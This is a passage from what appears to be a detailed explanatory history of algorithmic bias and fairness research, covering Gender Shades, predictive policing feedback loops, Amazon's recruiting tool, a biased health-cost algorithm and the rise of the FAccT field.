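| Share of activities or objects with amplification | 46% | 66% |
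| Average amplification where one sex had over 70% of the training images | 7.2 points | 8.1 points |

The average amplification was modest, and fewer than half of the activities showed any, but some changes were large. For example, men were 40% of the people serving in the training images but 12% in the model's labels.

The models were built to use such patterns. They score combinations of labels, so a kitchen makes "spatula" more likely when an object is hard to see, and "woman" more likely when a person is. If a photograph of someone cooking is too blurred to show the person's gender, the most probable label is always "woman", although a third of the people cooking are men. The employer's cut-off widened the gap between districts in a similar way.

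Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining the models. Their method adjusts the scores across a whole batch of images until, as far as possible, the predicted share of men for each activity is within five points of the share in the training data. It cut average amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points on imSitu's test images and from 4.0 to 2.1 on MS-COCO's, with almost no loss of accuracy. But because the method aims to match the training data, the models would still label about two thirds of the cooks as women even if it worked perfectly.

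Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, found that several book recommenders also repeated patterns in their users' ratings, recommending more books by women to users who had rated more of them. The strength of this effect depended on the algorithm. The researchers could also balance the recommendations between male and female authors with little loss of accuracy.

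### Gender Shades

These studies compared models with their training data. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru could not do this for commercial face classifiers because the companies did not disclose what data they had used, so *Gender Shades* (2018) tested the classifiers on a new set of faces.

Existing test sets were unsuitable because most of the people in them had lighter skin. In one US government collection, 79.6% of people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers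 used skin type rather than race because people of one race can look very different and racial categories vary between countries.

Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at sex and skin type together. Gebru explained in the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) that earlier tests had used geography as a proxy for race, and none had combined skin type with sex. They drew the idea from their own experience and from work on intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages related to race, sex and other traits combine.

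In April and May 2017, they sent the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, each of which labelled a face male or female. These are the shares that each product got wrong:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
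| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women were 21% of the people in the set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. A customer who saw only the last column would not have known this, and a separate table for skin type would not have shown it either. Face++ made fewer errors on darker men than on any other group, so women accounted for almost all of its errors on darker people.

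The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and people's skin types varied widely. The products misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker women there and none of the lighter women. The comparison is rough because it included only about 27 lighter women, but image quality is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The portraits were an easy test, with good light and people facing the camera.

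### Whether more data would help

More data would fix only some of these faults. GloVe had learned from 840 billion words, and more text from the same society would contain the same associations. The image models exaggerated an imbalance in their data, and Zhao and colleagues could reduce that exaggeration without new photographs. But if a classifier makes mistakes on darker-skinned women because it has seen too few of them, the obvious remedy is to collect more photographs. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), recommended collecting data in such cases rather than constraining the model.

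Many accounts explain the Gender Shades results this way. The explanation is plausible, but the study could not establish it without the companies' training data. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might not be the whole cause, and that it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found evidence that neural networks relied on lips, cheeks and eyes with cosmetics to classify a face as female. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), a follow-up study of similar faces also found the lowest accuracy for darker women, but concluded that skin type alone had a minimal effect. If so, adding darker faces to a training set would help only if they also varied in the features the classifier uses. Balancing a training set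 by sex may not equalize accuracy either. The Pew Research Center trained several models on equal numbers of images of women and men, and every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one sex.

### Retests and later audits

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

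The contrast suggests that public criticism led the three companies to improve, though they might have released better versions anyway. It also shows that the large gaps of 2017 were avoidable. Because the retest used the same faces, a company could have improved its results on portraits like these without doing as well on everyday photographs.

Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that labelling a face male or female is a different task from recognising a particular person. The second objection is correct. Gender Shades did not measure how often police software matches a face to the wrong person, and Buolamwini and Gebru had called for separate tests of identification. The first objection is weaker, because customers had been using the version that the researchers tested.

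Later audits found similar gaps elsewhere. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai's gender classifier, which no one had publicly audited before, showed notably larger differences between groups. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes a test in which five image-tagging products also did worse on people with dark skin. It also cites a study in which programs recognised household objects much more accurately in rich homes than in poor ones. This is dataset bias in Torralba and Efros's sense, and here it disadvantages people who are already poor.

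The error rates from 2017 and 2018 describe products that have since changed, so they are not a guide to current products. However, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that studies since Gender Shades have found similar disparities in face recognition, age estimation and emotion recognition, particularly at high-security thresholds, where a system requires a very close match before it accepts two photographs as the same person. The paper's own experiments measure the sex and skin tone of the people that two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, draw when the prompt mentions neither.

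## Policing, hiring and health records that misled models, 2016 to 2019

Buolamwini and Gebru could count a face classifier's mistakes because they knew the right answer for every portrait. People who build models for police forces, employers or hospitals usually have only a proxy for the right answer. A model can predict that proxy accurately and still mislead its users about one group more than another.

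*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. If the police record half the crimes in every district, their records allow a fair comparison between districts, but not if they record a larger share in some districts than in others. Rearrest, the label in the COMPAS dispute, may be biased in this way, but nobody could measure that bias from the Broward file.

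### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol is software that tells police where to patrol. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it and released it in 2011. It divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and picks out those where it expects the most crime. The forecast treats crimes like earthquakes, which have aftershocks:

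expected crime in a square = background rate + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

The sum runs over the crimes already recorded in the square, and t is the time since each one. Each crime raises the square's forecast by an amount that fades with time, where θ sets the size of the effect and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula does not use race, which the company presented as a protection against civil rights violations, but it counts only the crimes that get into police records.

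Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's predictive policing algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They could do this because PredPol's founders had published the algorithm. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate estimate of how many people use illegal drugs. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

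Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it would have sent patrols mostly to places already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

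That simulation assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes recorded. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the added crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted places then grew over the year. The 20% was an assumption, so the result shows that a feedback loop is possible but not how large a real one would be.

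Critics pointed out that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home, where the survey estimates place them. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. They wrote that they had never meant to single out PredPol, and that any reasonable model trained on those records would have made similar predictions. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This only partly answers the objection about location, since a nightclub may be far from its customers' homes, but misplaced drug users could hardly account for a 200-fold difference.

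### The feedback loop

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed such loops mathematically. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random in proportion to the number of crimes on record in each. Any crime the officer finds is added to the records. Mathematicians call this an urn model, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

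Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, but the records start with three crimes in North and one in South. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the officer find exactly one crime on every visit. These are the possible records after each day:

| | Crimes on record, North–South, and the chance of each |
|---|---|
| Start | 3–1 |
| Day 1 | 4–1 (75%), 3–2 (25%) |
| Day 2 | 5–1 (60%), 4–2 (30%), 3–3 (10%) |
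| Day 3 | 6–1 (50%), 5–2 (30%), 4–3 (15%), 3–4 (5%) |

On day 1, the officer has a 3 in 4 chance of going to North. If the officer goes there, the chance of going again on day 2 is 4 in 5, so the chance of going to North on both days is 75% × 80%, or the 60% in the table. After three days, there is only a 5% chance that South has more crimes on record.

Averaged over all possible runs, North's share of the records stays at exactly 75%, however long the process continues. So when crime rates are equal, the loop on average neither enlarges nor corrects the original error. In any single run, the share drifts and then settles at a level that depends on early luck. North has a 27% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the patrols, and South has a 12.5% chance of ending up with more than half. The true crime rate has no influence on where the share settles, whereas choosing districts by coin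 toss would eventually reveal that their crime rates are equal.

If the crime rates differ at all, the model eventually sends the officer only to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts where an officer finds a crime on 10% and 11% of visits. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second district on 52% of days, but the model will eventually send the officer there every day. The second district's share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of old ones, so its share of all records keeps rising.

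The feedback loop can take a very long time to concentrate patrols in the busier district. If the records started with one crime in each district and then grew exactly as the averages predict, the busier district would have more than 30 billion crimes on record before it got 90% of the patrols. The loop worked much faster in simulations with Lum and Isaac's data, because the gap in crime was wider and old records expired, so new ones kept their influence. The two Oakland areas with the most incidents started with 609 and 379 records. Based on their estimated crime rates, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it received nearly all of them.

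The problem comes from crimes that officers discover themselves. Residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the result was still wrong but much closer. Their formula implies sending about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland area instead of the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which they may not do in places where they distrust the police.

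Ensign and colleagues also proposed filtering the software's input without changing the software itself. If police spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in another, the filter discards nine in ten of the crimes they discover in the first and one in ten of those in the second. This cancels the effect of unequal patrol time (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so any remaining difference between the districts reflects crime rather than patrols. With this filter, the simulated PredPol forecasts fluctuated around the correct rates. The method works only if officers in every district find crimes in proportion to how many there are.

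### The developers' reply

PredPol's developers answered with a field experiment, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler described in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of the company. They accepted that a feedback loop might occur with drug arrests, but PredPol's Los Angeles trial had forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

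The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which had picked them. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the squares. Inside the squares, there were roughly twice as many arrests and twice as many crimes on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

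This is good evidence that the algorithm did not skew arrests much more than the analysts' maps did. But the analysts' maps may themselves have been unfair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they had no data on stops and searches. The design was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any crimes that officers discovered on the algorithm's days would have entered records that the analysts could use too. Brantingham and colleagues added that "pessimism may be warranted" if police applied such methods to arrests or to crimes that officers pursue at their own discretion.

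The Markup was the first outside the company to examine PredPol's real forecasts on a large scale, after the news site Gizmodo found them on an unsecured server. Its reporters analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to early 2021. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four and of Latino residents in seven.

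These forecasts came from a product that police forces had bought, and they fell most heavily on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. The Markup's reporters compared them with where people lived but had no independent measure of where crimes happened, so it isn't possible to tell from the forecasts alone how far they followed crime and how far they followed uneven recording. The company's chief executive said that an alternative version designed to spread patrols more evenly would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The Markup also found no sign of a feedback loop. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in the targeted areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one. Almost every department refused to disclose how its officers had acted on the forecasts.

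### Amazon's recruiting tool

On 10 October 2018 Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). According to five unnamed people familiar with the project, an Amazon team in Edinburgh had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team grew to about a dozen people. It made 500 models for different jobs and places, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data were résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

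According to the sources, Amazon had realised by 2015 that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The company edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. One source said that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", so vocabulary could act as a proxy, as districts did in the example of the invented employer.

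Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and sexism was only one of the reasons. The sources told Dastin that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), a trade press report, also cites the lack of strong candidates as a reason and describes the project as a trial that never reached a larger group.

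Everything about how the models treated women comes from five unnamed sources. Five sources are stronger evidence than one, and their account is technically plausible, but the article includes no scores, test results or internal documents. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems but said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It did not dispute the sources' statement that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone.

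It also does not explain what the models were trained to predict. If the label was whom Amazon had hired, the models may have learned from prejudiced decisions. If the models instead scored résumés by how closely they resembled those Amazon usually received, they could have penalised the word "women's" because it was rare, even if recruiters had treated every woman fairly. The problem would then be a skewed sample rather than a misleading label.

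Later accounts often include claims that Reuters did not report. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* says that Amazon used the tool and describes it as an example of a runaway feedback loop. Dastin did not report that the tool's recommendations changed whom Amazon hired or that those hires entered the training data, both of which a loop would require. Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found that interest in fairness in employment rose after the Reuters story appeared.

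### Health costs as a measure of illness

The strongest evidence came from a hospital. American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products. The industry estimates that health systems use such tools to assess about 200 million Americans a year.

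Unlike ProPublica with COMPAS, the researchers knew the algorithm's inputs, what it was built to predict, each patient's score, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile.

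The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more, insurers already hold the figures, and the programmes aim partly to save money. In a report, the Society of Actuaries judged the ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

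Cost turned out to mean different things for the two groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the scores were well calibrated for cost, the kind of evidence Northpointe had offered in defence of COMPAS. But at the score at which patients were automatically selected, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

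Obermeyer and colleagues found the reason by comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions. On average, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Poverty can make it hard to get to a doctor even with insurance, for example because of transport, work or childcare. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, or Black patients may trust doctors less. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

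The average Black patient's score was at the 52nd percentile, slightly above the average white patient's at the 50th. The difference should have been much larger, because Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Chakradhar (2019), in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, wrote incorrectly that the algorithm classified white patients overall as more ill.

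### What a fairer label would change

The study's best-known estimate is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people were that year, which can't be known in advance, so 46.5% is better as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of a new model's results.

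They also trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label, and tested them on patients held back from training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second model's top group accounted for less of the total cost (12.1% against 16.5%), but this is a drawback only if the aim is to find expensive patients.

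The doctors who made the final choice did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most chronic conditions predicted by the new model would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions. In an experimental version of the algorithm, this label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The figure does not measure any change in which patients hospitals enrolled.

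### Comparing the evidence

| Case | Kind of evidence | System in use? | Independent check on the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crime in Oakland | Simulation on real police records | No | Yes, survey estimates |
| PredPol in 38 places | Its actual predictions | Yes | No |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | News report, mostly from unnamed sources | On trial, extent disputed | No |
| Health-care algorithm | Audit of inputs, scores and outcomes | Yes | Yes, diagnoses and laboratory tests |

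Only the health-care study establishes that a system in use reproduced a bias in its data. It examined one hospital, but the manufacturer found the same result in its national data, despite having every reason to look for a different one. The Oakland work is good evidence that police records misrepresent drug crime and that an algorithm trained on them would too. It does not support firm conclusions about PredPol's burglary forecasts. The Amazon report is weaker evidence than either study.

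The health-care case also differs from the usual picture of biased data because the cost records were correct, so a check for errors would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would also have passed the standard tests of whether a measure is valid, since it is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well.

### Later work on the remedy

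A flawed label can be replaced only if someone has recorded a better one. Hospitals record diagnoses, but police have no complete record of the crimes they missed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore studied models that have to keep a flawed label, and found that giving such a model less information can improve it.

Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but the police catch half of all offenders where the first lives and a fifth where the second lives. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. A model that knows the neighbourhoods will correctly predict that the same rate of offending leads to more arrests in the first area, so it may rate the first person as the greater risk even though the second has probably offended more. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a developer should leave out a feature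 if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the label (here, arrest) but falls with the true outcome (offending), or the reverse.

They tried this on data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which described artificial patients resembling the real hospital patients. They built two models to predict cost, one using all 150 available features and the other leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The rule is harder to apply in policing, because a developer has to assume how a neighbourhood relates to unrecorded crimes.

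Other researchers have tried to make such faults easier to catch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks developers whether their label is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also warns about features that mainly reflect how often people see a doctor, such as colon cancer screening, which was a significant predictor in one stroke model although it has no bearing on strokes. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) still found no agreed numerical method for routinely checking health models in use.

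*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a method called AEquity, which compares possible labels before anyone builds the full model. In the health-cost case, AEquity needed records from only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, to identify the least biased of three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. Even the least biased label may be imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor can have undiagnosed illnesses.

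## How fairness became a research field, and what its critics said, 2014 to 2022

When Obermeyer and colleagues published their audit of the health-care algorithm in 2019, fairness researchers already had their own conference. The conference grew out of a workshop in Montreal in December 2014, before ProPublica examined COMPAS and before Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers.

### A White House report and a workshop

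At the start of 2014, President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large amounts of information, much of it about individuals. The reviewers reported in May. They cited Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, concluded that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more research and more technical experts to prevent such discrimination.

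That December, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors on individual fairness, held a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers quoted the White House report in their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, and wrote that the workshop "takes up this call". This is weak evidence that the report led to the workshop, since any organiser would want to mention a president's interest in the subject. Hardt had been working on fairness since at least 2011, and Barocas and Selbst's article on employment law was already circulating.

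The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended most of the day and described it in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe. She had left her job in 2011 to study these questions and believed at the time that nobody else was thinking about them. The data miners in Pisa and Eindhoven had been publishing on discrimination for up to three years by then, so her belief suggests that their work was not widely known.

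Michael Tschantz presented the experiment in which simulated men saw far more advertisements for highly paid jobs than simulated women. Sorelle Friedler explained how to repair data by ranking people within their own group. O'Neil recognised this as a form of affirmative action and approved of it. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let outsiders check whether an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone, though not whether the algorithm itself was fair.

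David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked with civil rights groups in Washington, led a discussion about how to persuade politicians. The participants agreed to look out for striking examples of what could go wrong because, as O'Neil put it, "people respond to stories, especially to stories with innocent victims". Seventeen months later, ProPublica opened its report on COMPAS with the story of Brisha Borden.

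### From FAT/ML to FAccT

Early fairness researchers had met with indifference. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), by Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, draws on 2022 interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe, several of whom had worked on fairness since its early days. An Italian professor recalled that before about 2015 computer scientists cared mainly about making programs efficient and able to handle more data. A researcher in Germany once searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair for analysts. A Dutch professor described "a relatively tough period" of trying to convince colleagues that the subject mattered.

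FAT/ML became an annual event, and in 2018 researchers held the first full conference, called FAT*. The asterisk, which programmers use to mean "anything can go here", stood for the various workshops whose names began with FAT. The 2021 meeting was the first to use the present name, FAccT. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), also began in 2018, and older machine learning conferences started to accept papers on fairness.

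In March 2018, Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth brought about 50 experts from universities, companies and government to Philadelphia to discuss the theory of algorithmic fairness. Their account of the meeting, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), describes a fast-growing literature whose basic questions remained open. Researchers had not found a fully convincing definition of fairness, and most studied only one-time decisions.

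*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined all 224 papers from the FAccT conferences of 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. A paper could count under several topics. About 61% of the papers came from science and engineering and 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts. Legal, ethical and social research became more common over the four years, but machine learning still dominated.

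Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 replied, so the answers may mostly reflect people with strong opinions. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to other disciplines. They were less sure that having reviewers from many disciplines had improved the reviewing, and gave that an average of 3.11. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds called themselves liberal and none conservative or libertarian.

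### Companies and toolkits

Large technology companies hired fairness researchers and set up teams for them. In 2018 IBM released AIF360, a free software toolkit, and Microsoft later released a similar one called Fairlearn. A developer loads a file of records into AIF360 and specifies which column holds the protected attribute and which outcome is favourable. The software calculates measures such as the gap in acceptance rates between groups. It can also apply published methods for reducing bias, including Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and adjusting decisions to achieve equalized odds.

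With toolkits, companies did not have to program these methods themselves. Fahimi and colleagues add that toolkits helped academics work with companies, since a company could ask for a particular measure and check the result. They also saw a risk that people would come to see something as unfair only if a toolkit measured it.

Several of the scientists they interviewed thought companies were interested mainly because they expected regulation. The Italian professor said companies' interest was "motivated by the rules, by the law", and that the same had happened with privacy twenty years earlier. He had also worked with a bank on a fair credit model. In theory the team could have built separate models to predict default within six months and within a year, so each user could choose the most suitable one, but the bank did not have the budget to build and maintain them.

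Companies take part in much of the research, but university researchers more often lead it. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, studied 692 papers on bias in AI. Among the institutions that contributed most to general fairness research, Google had the largest share of authors, at 18.6%. Its share of first authors, who usually lead the work, was 9.6%, behind Carnegie Mellon and Cornell.

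### How fast the field grew

Counts of fairness papers depend heavily on the search method. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021 at seven computer science conferences and more than 20 workshops. Shrestha and colleagues give some yearly figures for their 692 papers: 53 in 2021, 145 in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. They describe the growth up to 2021 as gradual and note that the later jump coincided with the spread of large language models.

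Their search probably makes the jump look larger than it was. Their collection has only 205 papers published through the end of 2022, while Fabris and colleagues found more than twice as many in a shorter period.

Fairness research's share of all machine learning research is more informative than its number of papers, because machine learning was growing fast. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the rate of publication rose greatly after 2015 in all five subfields it covers. If fairness research had only kept pace with machine learning, its share would have stayed the same.

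*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) measured a similar share. Researchers had posted 71,605 machine learning papers on a large preprint site by September 2020, and had also labelled 1,077 of them, or 1.5% overall, "computers and society". The share had risen over the years, and in September 2020 it was 3.16%. The label is only a rough measure of fairness research, because it also covers projects that use machine learning against problems such as poverty and disease. But the rising share suggests that the growth of machine learning papers does not fully explain the growth of fairness research.

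### Whether demonstrations of bias caused the growth

In 2018 Chouldechova and Roth wrote that academic interest had exploded in the previous two years, a period that began with ProPublica's report. This timing fits the idea that demonstrations of bias created the field, but other things were happening at the same time.

| Year | Demonstrations of bias | Definitions and theorems | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
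| 2011 | | Individual fairness | |
| 2013 | Arrest advertisements | | |
| 2014 | Job advertisements shown to simulated users | Test of data for disparate impact | White House report, FAT/ML |
| 2016 | COMPAS, word embeddings, Oakland drug arrests | Equalized odds, incompatibility theorem | |
| 2018 | Gender Shades, Amazon's recruiting tool | | FAT* conference, AIF360 |
| 2019 | Health-care algorithm | | |

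Sweeney's study is a better candidate for having founded the field than the best-known demonstrations. It came out before the White House review, and the reviewers used it as evidence. The best-known demonstrations came too late, after a definition of fairness, a workshop and a government report.

In *L'équité dans la machine* (2022), the French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid credits privacy specialists with putting fairness on the scientific agenda. Helen Nissenbaum, Cynthia Dwork and Latanya Sweeney, often called the pioneers of the field, had all worked on privacy first. Privacy research had already brought philosophers and computer scientists together to turn an abstract value into mathematics, and Dwork's reputation helped to establish fairness as a speciality. This account fits FAT/ML better than it fits the data miners of 2008, although the Pisa group had also borrowed an idea from privacy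 research.

This community helps explain why COMPAS had an effect that St George's did not. Kleinberg and colleagues published their incompatibility theorem within four months of ProPublica's report, but in 1988 no group of computer scientists was ready to turn the medical school's program into a research problem.

ProPublica also published its data, so its report gave researchers material to work on as well as a reason to care. Of the 558 articles that Fabris and colleagues found, 81 used the COMPAS file. Some of the scientists Fahimi and colleagues interviewed had also used biased datasets, years earlier, to persuade doubtful colleagues that there was something to study.

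Lenders and Oloo looked for such effects in their 1,570 papers from computer science and law. The share that focused on a particular area of life, such as health or criminal justice, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Papers on criminal risk assessment increased after ProPublica's report, and papers on employment increased after the Reuters story about Amazon. This suggests that the two cases influenced what researchers studied, but it doesn't show that they enlarged the field, because some of these researchers might otherwise have written about fairness in general.

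These figures may also understate the influence of COMPAS. Many computer scientists used the COMPAS file only to test general methods, and Lenders and Oloo did not count those papers as being about criminal justice.

The citation evidence is also mixed. Laufer and colleagues sorted papers into groups that often cite one another and found the most-cited paper in each. In the group on word embeddings it was Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of gender stereotypes, and in the group on images it was Gender Shades, both of which are demonstrations. In the large group on fairness and machine learning, it was Hardt and colleagues' paper on equalized odds, which proposed a definition.

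Company money is a weaker explanation for the field's beginnings. AIF360 appeared four years after the first workshop, and the scientists interviewed by Fahimi and colleagues described companies becoming interested when they expected regulation. Government and company money did help the field keep growing. Most of those interviewed were working on an EU-funded project. One professor called research projects "just a funding tool", and another valued them partly because they secured jobs for his students. Success also attracted people who wanted to publish on a popular topic. An early researcher complained that once a subject is "over-hyped", many people "aim to publish rather than to do something useful".

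The new institutions also encouraged demonstrations of bias. Tschantz presented his advertising experiment at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Buolamwini and Gebru published Gender Shades at the first FAT* conference. By 2018, researchers who found bias in a product could present it to an audience that knew how to use the finding. So although demonstrations probably sped up the field's growth after 2016, some also resulted from that growth.

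### The abstraction traps

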